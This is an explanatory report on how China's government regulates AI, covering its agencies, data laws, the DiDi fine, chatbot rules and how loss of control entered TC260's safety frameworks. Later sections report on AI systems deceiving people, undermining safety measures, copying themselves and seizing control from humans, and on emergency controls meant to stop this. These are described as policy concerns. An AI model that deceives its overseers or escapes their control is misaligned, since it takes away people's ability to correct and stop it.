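# China's government and its worries about AI: jobs, data security and loss of control

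## How China makes AI policy, and what its officials mean by AI security

China's government promotes artificial intelligence (AI) for economic growth while regulating its dangers. The State Council, the country's cabinet, made AI a national development goal in 2017, and since 2021 regulators have issued some of the world's first binding rules on algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. Officials worry that AI will eliminate jobs and leak sensitive data, and that humans will lose control of it. They discuss much of this using the word *anquan* (安全), which translators render as either "safety" or "security".

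### Who decides

The Chinese Communist Party has authority over the state. Its commissions, small groups of top leaders, give political direction and approval, and the ministries below them write nearly all the rules on AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide for American officials ahead of talks in 2026, Matt Sheehan attributes the Party's power over the state to direct reporting lines and to the Party committees inside state bodies. He warns that outsiders can hardly see the rivalries between agencies, and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

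The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data and public AI services. It is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping, China's leader, used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is under the CAC and drafts technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and ways to address them.

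After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China's leaders apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works. But since mid-2023, the NDRC's signature has come directly after the CAC's on key regulations.

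Other ministries have narrower parts:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles AI in industry and co-signs the CAC's rules. Its research institute, CAICT, tests AI systems and helps to set standards.
- The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls.
- The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, the human resources ministry for short, is responsible for employment, labour rules and social insurance.
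- The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology led early AI planning. Since 2023 it has housed the office of the Party's science and technology commission, and it now advises leaders on the long-term direction of the field.

### From a leader's phrase to a binding rule

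A policy usually starts as a phrase in a speech or Party document and gains detail as it moves down the hierarchy. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the process as a funnel in which events raise a problem, Party ideology frames it, scholars, journalists and companies debate it, and the bureaucracy turns the result into text.

The rules on recommendation algorithms took about four years to develop. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms chose what each user saw, because it feared losing its power to set the public agenda. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee called for measures on such algorithms. The CAC published a draft in August 2021 and, with three other agencies, the final provisions that December. During those four years, reports on the dangerous working conditions of food delivery riders caused a public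 outcry, and officials added protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. They also created the algorithm registry, a database where developers must file details of how they train and deploy their systems. Later rules on deepfakes and chatbots used the same registry.

Companies have some influence on policy as it is being made. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the 2022 regulation. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring chatbot makers to ensure that their training data and their chatbots' answers were "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan thought might be impossible to meet. The final rules that July were much less restrictive.

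The title of a Chinese document shows roughly how much force it has.

| Type | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 |
| Administrative regulations (条例) | State Council | Bind companies and agencies nationwide | Network Data Security Management Regulations, 2024 |
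| Provisions (规定), measures (办法), interim measures (暂行办法) | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Bind companies | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 |
| Opinions (意见) and plans (规划) | Party centre, State Council, ministries, local governments | Instruct officials; create few direct duties for companies | AI+ Opinions, 2025 |
| Standards, frameworks, practice guides | TC260 and other technical bodies | Mostly guidance, though regulators rely on some standards in mandatory tests | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 |

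"Interim" measures are as binding as others, but a "draft for comment" (征求意见稿) is not binding. The top row contains no general AI law. An index of 40 official documents, zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, has two entries titled "Artificial Intelligence Law", both proposals by scholars. The State Council put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for 2026, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

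A policy document's formal rank is a poor guide to its practical effect. The AI+ initiative, the State Council's programme to spread AI through the economy and society, is based on documents called opinions, which rank low in the table. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) dates its launch to the December 2024 Central Economic Work Conference, a yearly meeting of the leadership, and describes it as mostly a rallying signal in its first months. In August 2025 the State Council issued detailed Opinions to every province and ministry. That December, Chongqing published its own action plan, and eight central bodies finished one for manufacturing, published as MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines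 to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents as a further step in the initiative.

Technical standards also gain force through the CAC, which requires developers of public chatbots to register their models and pass tests before launch. Standards spell out what the tests contain, so a company that ignores one of these standards may not get its product to market. TC260's secretariat, however, classes its practice guides as technical documents that offer guidance. One example is TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI whose drafters included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group.

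Some foreign commentators dismiss the whole ladder because Xi and the Party can disregard their own rules. Sheehan accepts that this reflects something real about power in China, but argues that the requirements still change what companies build and affect other countries that import Chinese technology.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which is protection from accidents, and security, which is protection from enemies, as the translator notes in the English edition of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). A single paragraph on *anquan* governance in that document covers workplace accidents, natural disasters, policing and national security. Elsewhere, the document uses the same word when discussing AI systems that invent facts or show bias.

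For most of the CAC's history as an AI regulator, its officials have used the word more narrowly, to mean "content security", the political risk of what a system might write or spread. So when a Chinese company reports that its chatbot has passed an *anquan* assessment, the testers may have checked mainly for forbidden political content. Sheehan sees the scope widening since about 2024 to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of agents. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control in the second version of TC260's framework, with no less focus on information content.

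Officials usually pair security with development (发展) and say the state must pursue both at once. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI governance, describes a "safety core" set inside a "development flywheel". *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls the approach a "familiar dual-track playbook".

The formula doesn't specify which half takes priority when they conflict, and the government's emphasis has changed. Between 2020 and 2022 the government cracked down on its large technology companies. The leadership then shifted towards encouragement, alarmed by the gap with the United States that ChatGPT had revealed.

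Local plans show more exactly which goals officials must meet. Chinese planners mark each indicator in a plan as "expected" (预期性), a result they hope for, or "binding" (约束性), a result officials must deliver. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), the city's AI plan to 2030, contains thirteen indicators. Eleven are expected, including computing power, the number of AI companies and the rate of AI adoption. The two binding ones concern content: illegal information may make up at most 5% of training data, and at least 90% of what models generate must pass inspection. This is only one city's plan, so it may not reflect priorities elsewhere.

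### Why the state wants AI, and what it counts

One reason is that the population is ageing. About 300 million people will retire within a decade, which strains pension budgets and shrinks the workforce, according to The Indian Express' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy*. Another reason is slowing growth. In March 2026 the government set a growth target of 4.5% to 5% for the year, the lowest since the 1990s, and policymakers hope AI will raise productivity enough to offset the slowdown.

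Rivalry with the United States influences all of China's AI policy, though analysts differ on what Beijing is competing to achieve. MERICS, a German research institute on China, contrasts China's effort to spread AI through particular industries with American spending on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American think tank, argues that Beijing is pursuing both wide use and artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, as one project. The draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 at least partly supports Jamestown's reading, because the government promises in it to explore paths to general intelligence (Xinhua, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development*, 2026).

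A few technical terms recur in these policies. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with tools, such as booking tickets or operating a computer, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Huanqiu's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?*, a commentary on the May 2026 guidelines, defines an agent as a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision, interaction and execution. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Chongqing's planners list it among the ordinary tools for transferring a large model's abilities to smaller ones.

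In the AI+ Opinions, the State Council set a target penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and aimed for China to have fully entered a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035. In the Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the rate applies to "new-generation smart terminals, agents *and other applications*", but the English translation drops the last three words. Smart terminals include AI-equipped phones, computers, cars, household devices and wearables, so a family that replaces an old phone could raise the figure without any change in how a factory or hospital works.

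The State Council did not say what its target is a percentage of. Singer reads it as AI applications across 90% of large parts of the economy, while Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, reads it as a rate across society. The United States Studies Centre, in Australia, found no guidance on how to measure it. In December 2025, Chongqing promised to reach over 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, in the Municipal Government's action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). Seven months later, the city printed a dash in place of a 2025 starting value, and its officials still had to build the statistical system to track progress. The nearest national baseline is the number of people using generative AI, which was about 250 million, or one in 5.6, at the end of 2024, according to the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告* (2025).

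Singer doubts there is enough money to do more than this. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in early 2025, and he expects most AI+ projects to stall because too few investors are willing to wait for returns. The State Council defined its target so loosely that it could nominally reach 90% even if he is right.

### Three worries and the Party's stake in them

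Chongqing's plan to 2030 covers data leaks, the limits of highly autonomous agents and AI's effect on employment in a single chapter on keeping AI *anquan* (safe or secure) and controllable. Each of these issues affects the Party's authority differently.

Jobs matter to the Party because its claim to rule rests partly on rising living standards. Stephen G. describes this as a social contract between the Party and the people, and expects officials to treat AI job losses as a question of social stability. Officials are already careful with unemployment figures. When the youth rate reached 21.3% in mid-2023, the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing it for several months, then resumed with a new method, under which the rate still reached 18.9% in August 2025. In the AI+ Opinions, the State Council asked for AI to create new jobs and for innovation to go to fields that employ many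 people, but it did not yet set limits on replacing workers.

Officials' worries about data include both espionage and control of information. Chinese law has a category of "important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Employees can now leak such data by putting internal files into a chatbot. The Party also wants to decide what information circulates in China, which is why it acted against ByteDance's news feeds in 2017, long before chatbots were common.

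Loss of control (失控) means an AI system acting outside effective human oversight. It ranges from an agent that breaks its limits to a system that competes with people for power. The milder cases are a practical concern because agents operate computers directly and with wide permissions. Huanqiu's commentary lists faulty automated trades, misdirected equipment and leaked private data. A system that competed for power would threaten any government, but the prospect is especially sensitive for a party that insists on leading everything. The State Council wrote the Party's leadership into every stage of AI+. Even so, Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and they rely on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing to keep it under control.

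## 2017 to 2023: the first worries are data and information

China's government worried first about data and the control of information, and it was making rules about both years before ChatGPT appeared. Three laws, on network security, data and personal information, came into force between 2017 and 2021, and the CAC later based its chatbot rules on them.

### Three data laws

The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017. It applies to "network operators", which in practice means almost any business with a website or an app. According to *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, operators must keep network logs for at least six months, obtain consent before collecting personal information, report leaks, and help the police and state security bodies with investigations. Messaging and publishing platforms must turn away users who do not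 give their real identity. The law covers speech as well as hacking. Article 12 forbids anyone to use the internet to incite subversion, promote separatism or spread false information that disrupts the economic or social order.

Operators of "critical information infrastructure" have heavier duties. They run networks in fields such as energy, transport and finance, where a failure or leak could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. They must store the personal information and important data they gather in mainland China there, and they need a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

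The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. A new Article 20 on AI, translated by the Georgetown University research centre CSET in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for infrastructure operators that neglect their security duties from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to the US Library of Congress' *China* (2026).

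The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers any record of information, on paper or on a computer. Officials must grade data by the harm that altering, leaking or stealing it would cause. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the law, companies that handle important data must name a person responsible for protecting it, assess the risks periodically and report the results to regulators. A stricter system applies to "core national data", which concerns national security and the lifelines of the economy. Regulators may review any handling of data that could affect national security, and companies cannot appeal the decision. Nobody may give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

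The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November 2021. Kennedys' *PRC enacts the Personal Information Protection Law* (2021), a law firm's summary, compares its role to that of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Companies need a legal basis, most often consent, to use personal information, and may collect only the minimum they need. Sensitive information, such as faces, health records and movements, generally requires separate consent. Article 24 bars companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices, and lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them. The maximum fine is 5% of a company's annual turnover, far above the limits in the other two laws.

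### What counts as important data

Neither the Cybersecurity Law nor the Data Security Law defines "important data". The Data Security Law requires ministries and regions to draw up catalogues for their own fields. The CAC gave a general definition in its 2022 measures on sending data abroad. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), the definition covers data that could harm the country if leaked, altered or misused.

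That wording made it hard for a company to tell whether, for example, its maps or sales records qualified. The CAC removed much of this uncertainty in March 2024, when it said that a company need not seek an assessment on the grounds that its data is "important" unless the authorities have told it that the data qualifies or have published a notice saying so.

Some published lists are very specific. A 2026 list for connected cars from the Beijing Municipal Government includes data used to unlock or start a vehicle remotely, serious vulnerabilities that the maker has not disclosed, and supply-chain data above a certain scale. Duties have also become more exact, and under measures that took effect in August 2026, handlers of important data must assess their risks every year, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

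### When data may leave China

The CAC's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* of March 2024 (English version in Hao, 2024) set the current thresholds. Companies count the people whose information they have sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

| What the company sends abroad | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Pass a CAC security assessment |
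| Any personal information, if the company runs critical information infrastructure | Pass a CAC security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 1 million people or more, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Pass a CAC security assessment |
| Ordinary personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | Sign a standard contract with the recipient or obtain certification |
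| Ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these procedures |

A company may send personal information abroad without clearance to book a flight or hotel for a customer, to manage its own staff or to protect someone's life in an emergency. Free trade zones may publish lists of the data that still needs clearance, and companies there can send everything else freely. The exemptions for personal information do not cover important data.

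The 2022 rules were much stricter. A company needed an assessment once it had sent abroad ordinary information on 100,000 people since the start of the *previous* year, and any company holding data on more than 1 million people needed one before exporting any personal information. The CAC raised the main threshold tenfold within two years, while the government was trying to encourage business again. Certification became a working alternative to the standard contract only in January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

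For an assessment, a company first writes its own report on the risks. It sends this report and its draft contract with the foreign recipient to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the file to the CAC. Officials consider whether the transfer is necessary, how sensitive the data is, and what laws and security conditions apply in the recipient's country. They have 45 working days from accepting the application, and can take longer over complicated cases. A company may ask the CAC to reconsider, but the second decision is final.

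Conventus Law describes how the CAC applied the test of necessity to a hotel company, which had requested an assessment because its online booking business sent customers' data abroad. The CAC did not find enough need for the transfer. When the company kept sending the data, the CAC acted against it for breaking the Personal Information Protection Law. Regulators used the data laws again in 2026, when they opened an inquiry into the AI laboratories DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

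### The DiDi case

DiDi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, received the best-known penalty under these laws. It listed its shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after regulators had warned it to wait. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review. TechNode's *China fines Didi $1.2 billion more than a year into cybersecurity probe* (2022) reported that the CAC then ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. The CAC also barred the company from taking new users. DiDi's share price fell sharply, and the company later left the New York exchange.

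On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the announcement contains a long list of findings. Investigators counted 16 violations, going back to June 2015 and involving 64.7 billion items of personal information. Among them were:

- nearly 12 million screenshots taken from users' photo albums;
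- 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data;
- 57.8 million drivers' identity card numbers, stored without encryption;
- 54 billion items of analysis of where passengers intended to travel, which DiDi had carried out without clearly telling them.

The last item makes up about five-sixths of the total, so most of what the CAC counted was DiDi's use of data to predict behaviour, something all kinds of recommendation algorithms do.

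The CAC also accused DiDi of handling data in ways that seriously affected national security, and of pretending to comply while evading supervision. It kept the details secret on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot check whether the data endangered the state or whether the CAC was mainly punishing DiDi for its disobedience over the listing.

Three specialists discussed the DiDi decision in DigiChina's *Forum* (2022). Mingli Shi noted that the CAC had opened a cybersecurity case but ended it with a privacy penalty. She attributed the size of the fine to the 5% turnover clause, and objected that the CAC had applied laws to conduct that predated them. The CAC answered that the violations had continued after each law took effect. Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School noted that the CAC never explained how it calculated the fine, so other companies could learn little from it. Xiaomeng Lu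 of the consultancy Eurasia Group put more weight on the listing, which DiDi had pushed through without Beijing's approval. The official announcement does not mention the listing.

Lu's explanation fits the order of events, since the review began within days of the share sale, but the privacy findings are too detailed to dismiss as a pretext. The fine came to more than 4% of DiDi's annual revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). The case showed other companies that the CAC would use its new powers against a national champion.

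### Algorithms join the export list

The government had already begun to treat some algorithms as assets that foreigners needed permission to obtain. In August 2020 the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. On 28 August China's commerce and science ministries added 23 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence, according to Xinhua's *China lists new limits on tech exports* (2020).

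Two of the additions mattered to TikTok. One was "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis", the system that picks each user's next video. The other was AI interface technology, including speech recognition. The catalogue doesn't name ByteDance, but Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor, as saying that both items might cover the company's technology. In a note to CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020), the translator suggested that by quoting an academic, Beijing kept the freedom to approve a sale.

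The commerce ministry denied having any company in mind and called the revision a routine update of the 2008 list (Zhong 2020, *No bias in tech export curbs*). The timing makes the denial hard to believe. Under the revised list, a buyer of TikTok needed Beijing's consent to obtain its recommendation system along with the app. The ministries reissued the whole list in December 2023, and a 2026 proposal would extend it to AI models.

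### Rules for chatbots

ChatGPT raised the older question of forbidden speech in a new form, because a chatbot can write original sentences that no censor has seen. The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

MIT Technology Review's *China isn't waiting to set down rules on generative AI* (2023) observed that parts of the draft would have been familiar to AI critics in the West. Developers had to respect privacy and intellectual property in their training data, avoid discrimination and be open about how they had obtained and labelled the data. Other parts came from China's existing internet controls. Users had to register under their real names, and chatbots' output had to reflect "the core values of socialism". The maximum fine was only 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, which the magazine took as a sign that the government did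 not want to scare companies away from AI.

After companies and scholars had commented on the draft, the CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August. The agencies softened the draft in five main places.

| Issue | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI to serve the public | Public services only, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
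| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Developers must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective steps to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not repeat them | Stop them promptly, correct the model and report to regulators |
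| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No separate fine; existing laws apply |

The change in scope probably mattered most to industry. A bank could now test a model on its own staff, or a laboratory could train one, without applying to the CAC. The requirement about socialist values and the ban on content that might incite subversion or damage national unity remained.

Before a general chatbot reaches the Chinese public, its developer has to go through several steps:

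1. The developer decides whether the service has "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". Regulators apply this phrase to nearly every chatbot open to the public.
2. It assesses the security of its own model. Since February 2024 it has had detailed instructions from TC260, which listed 31 risks, beginning with violations of socialist values. A data source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content is unusable. The developer needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
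3. It files the results with the provincial cyberspace office, along with the keywords, the test questions and its rules for labelling data. Officials try out the model themselves and send the file to the CAC in Beijing.
4. It also enters its algorithm in the CAC's algorithm registry.

In practice, a developer must wait for approval before launch, although officials call the procedure "filing" (备案), which suggests that giving notice is enough. The first group of companies, including the search engine Baidu with its Ernie Bot, opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023.

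### The National Security Commission takes up AI

While the CAC was revising the draft, the Party's leaders discussed AI as a matter of national security. On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired the first meeting of the new National Security Commission, the Party body that directs security policy. According to the English account published by China's State Council, participants agreed to "improve security governance of network data and artificial intelligence". In the Chinese text, a single word, *anquan* (security), covers both network data and AI. The phrase appears in a list of tasks that starts with "political security", the protection of Party rule.

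That phrase was the only mention of AI. The two documents the commission approved were about early warning of security risks and public education. Xi's officials spoke of preparing for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", but they were describing China's security situation in general. News reports that put this warning next to the mention of AI made the leaders sound more alarmed about the technology than the official account supports.

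On the same day, hundreds of scientists and executives, most prominently in the United States, signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. The Los Angeles Times article *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* reported both events and quoted the Chinese newspaper *Beijing Youth Daily* on the need to ensure the "ability to control AI". "Controllable" was already a standard term in Chinese technology policy. Neither the newspaper's sentence nor the commission's account describes a system that escapes its operators or resists them.

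China's early AI rules did not address mass job loss. The State Council's 2017 AI plan acknowledged that the technology could change the structure of employment. On employment, however, the 2021 rules on algorithms covered only how software managed delivery riders. The generative AI measures of July 2023 contain no provisions for workers whom chatbots might replace or for models that act against their operators' instructions.

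## 2024 and 2025: loss of control enters official documents

While regulators wrote the chatbot rules, some of China's leading scientists were already warning about AI systems that act against their operators. In September 2024, TC260 included this danger in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. A year later, in the second version, it made preventing loss of control a principle of AI governance.

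### The scientists

Chinese researchers had discussed machines becoming more intelligent than humans long before ChatGPT. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, who later led the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, wrote about a "superbrain". According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental obstacle to building a machine that surpassed the human brain, and expected the world to know by 2025 whether it could be done.

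The most prominent advocate has been Andrew Yao (姚期智), a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. In July 2024 the state news agency Xinhua drew on that paper in an article about AI agents that might deceive people, undermine safety measures and escape human control, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17*. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Its newsletter is one of the fullest records of this period, though its staff take part in some of the events they report on.

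Yao also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023. Signatories of the statement from the third meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the start-up Zhipu AI. They asked governments to create authorities able to detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks. They also wanted developers of frontier models to show these authorities that their systems do not cross agreed red lines.

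TC260 published its first framework the day after the Venice meeting ended, so the meeting's statement can hardly have shaped the text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, later cited Hinton's warnings and the Venice meeting when explaining the framework in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. They described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns".

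The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025. Earlier, the scientists had placed the danger mainly in the future. In their "Shanghai Consensus" they wrote that some existing AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Yao signed it, as did Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance.

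Several of these people had direct access to government. In September 2024 Beijing's municipal authorities set up an institute for AI safety and governance under Zeng Yi, an AI ethics specialist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its deputy director came from CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. Hinton and Yao met Shanghai's Party secretary, a member of the Politburo, in July 2025. The official account did not specify which risks they discussed.

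### The Party's decisions

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for several years. Its decision called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, using the broad word *anquan*, but did not specify what those systems should prevent. In an interview that August, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, spoke of standards for safety testing and emergency response, and of stopping misuse such as leaks of personal information, fabricated news and breaches of intellectual property. None of his examples involved an AI system escaping control, so the plenum is weak evidence that the leadership had taken up the scientists' warning.

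Officials then began including AI in their emergency planning. The National Emergency Response Plan, which the government revised in February 2025 for the first time in twenty years, lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days after its release, the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held a study session on public security. The official account of the session groups AI with disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity.

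On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions the leaders hear a lecture from an expert, and Xi speaks. At this one he said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as "unprecedented risks and challenges". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* identifies this as the first time the Chinese government had used that phrase about AI. Xi also called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, which was a more specific request than the plenum's.

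Much of the speech was about development, including self-reliance in advanced chips, tax incentives and government procurement. The official summary mentions neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence, and Xi's goal of AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" was an old slogan. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had used it ten days earlier in an essay for the Party journal *Qiushi*. AI was the only technology he named in the essay's passage on technological change. Concordia AI takes Chen's use of the slogan as a sign of concern about loss of control, but it is weak evidence, because Chinese officials also call a technology "controllable" when it does not depend on foreign suppliers.

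Zheng Nanning, an expert in computer vision who had rarely spoken in public about large models, gave the April lecture to the Politburo. Three months later he warned the World AI Conference in Shanghai that once AI took charge of its own training, it could develop beyond "the boundaries of human forecasts and control". It is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

### CnAISDA, the safety network

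Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up government institutes to study and test the most capable AI models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders announced in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and two government-linked think tanks, including CAICT. Xue Lan presented it in Paris as a way to combine Chinese expertise and talk to foreign institutes. At another event there, Fu Ying linked its mission to both the safety of present applications and "future AI risks".

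The founders said they had the government's backing, but no official confirmed it until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the economic planning agency NDRC, told the World AI Conference that the institutions had created CnAISDA "with the support of the government". He spoke at a session on development and safety that CnAISDA organised, its first major public activity since Paris. At the same session, CAICT released updated voluntary safety commitments for AI companies.

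In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called the creation of CnAISDA a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China, but expected the association to face substantial challenges at home. That October, the same three wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it still faced obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. It had no clear domestic mandate, and outsiders could not tell how much model testing it could do itself. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the global AI cooperation organisation China had proposed in July 2025 would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

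### Framework 1.0: a single sentence about the future

TC260 released version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, such as biased data or stolen models, from those that arise when people use it, such as cyberattacks or fraud. The loss-of-control scenario is the last entry in the second group, listed under "ethical risks" after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order.

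The one-sentence entry describes a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power and tries to take control from humans. Elsewhere TC260 uses "loss of control" in a milder sense, for failures that improper use or an outside attack might cause in systems such as self-driving cars.

The framework ends with a table that matches every risk to technical countermeasures. For the future scenario, the only countermeasure TC260 lists is efficient emergency controls for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. Such controls might help a power company shut down a faulty system, but they would do little about a model still in the laboratory or one that has copied itself to a computer elsewhere.

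Some of the general advice comes closer to the problem:

- Developers should find reliable methods of alignment, meaning ways to make a model act on human values, and should be able to return to an earlier version of a commercial product.
- Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.
- Systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold should be registered and have safety protection throughout their life cycle.

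TC260 did not set the threshold. Concordia AI concluded at the time that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for the most serious risks.

### Framework 2.0: the "leap" and a new principle

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work under the CAC's guidance, with contributions from research institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The preface says AI had advanced "beyond expectation" within a year. It cites reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and small but capable open models that almost anyone can run.

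| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control scenario | A future AI obtains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control | The same steps, after a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence |
| Where it appears | Last of the "ethical risks" of using AI | In a new category of "derivative" risks, which affect society as a whole |
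| Governing principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| Main response | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, with circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations |
| Grading | General call to grade AI systems | Five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious |
| Safety advice | Arranged by role: developers, providers, users | Arranged by stage, from development to use |
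| Employment | AI is changing traditional views of work | AI is sharply reducing demand for traditional labour |

The "leap" matters because it would leave regulators no time to react. If AI improved steadily, they could test each new model and adjust their rules, but after a sudden jump they would have to rely on controls already in place, such as the circuit breakers. According to Sheehan and Singer, the drafters put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, where they wrote that people must keep final decision-making power.

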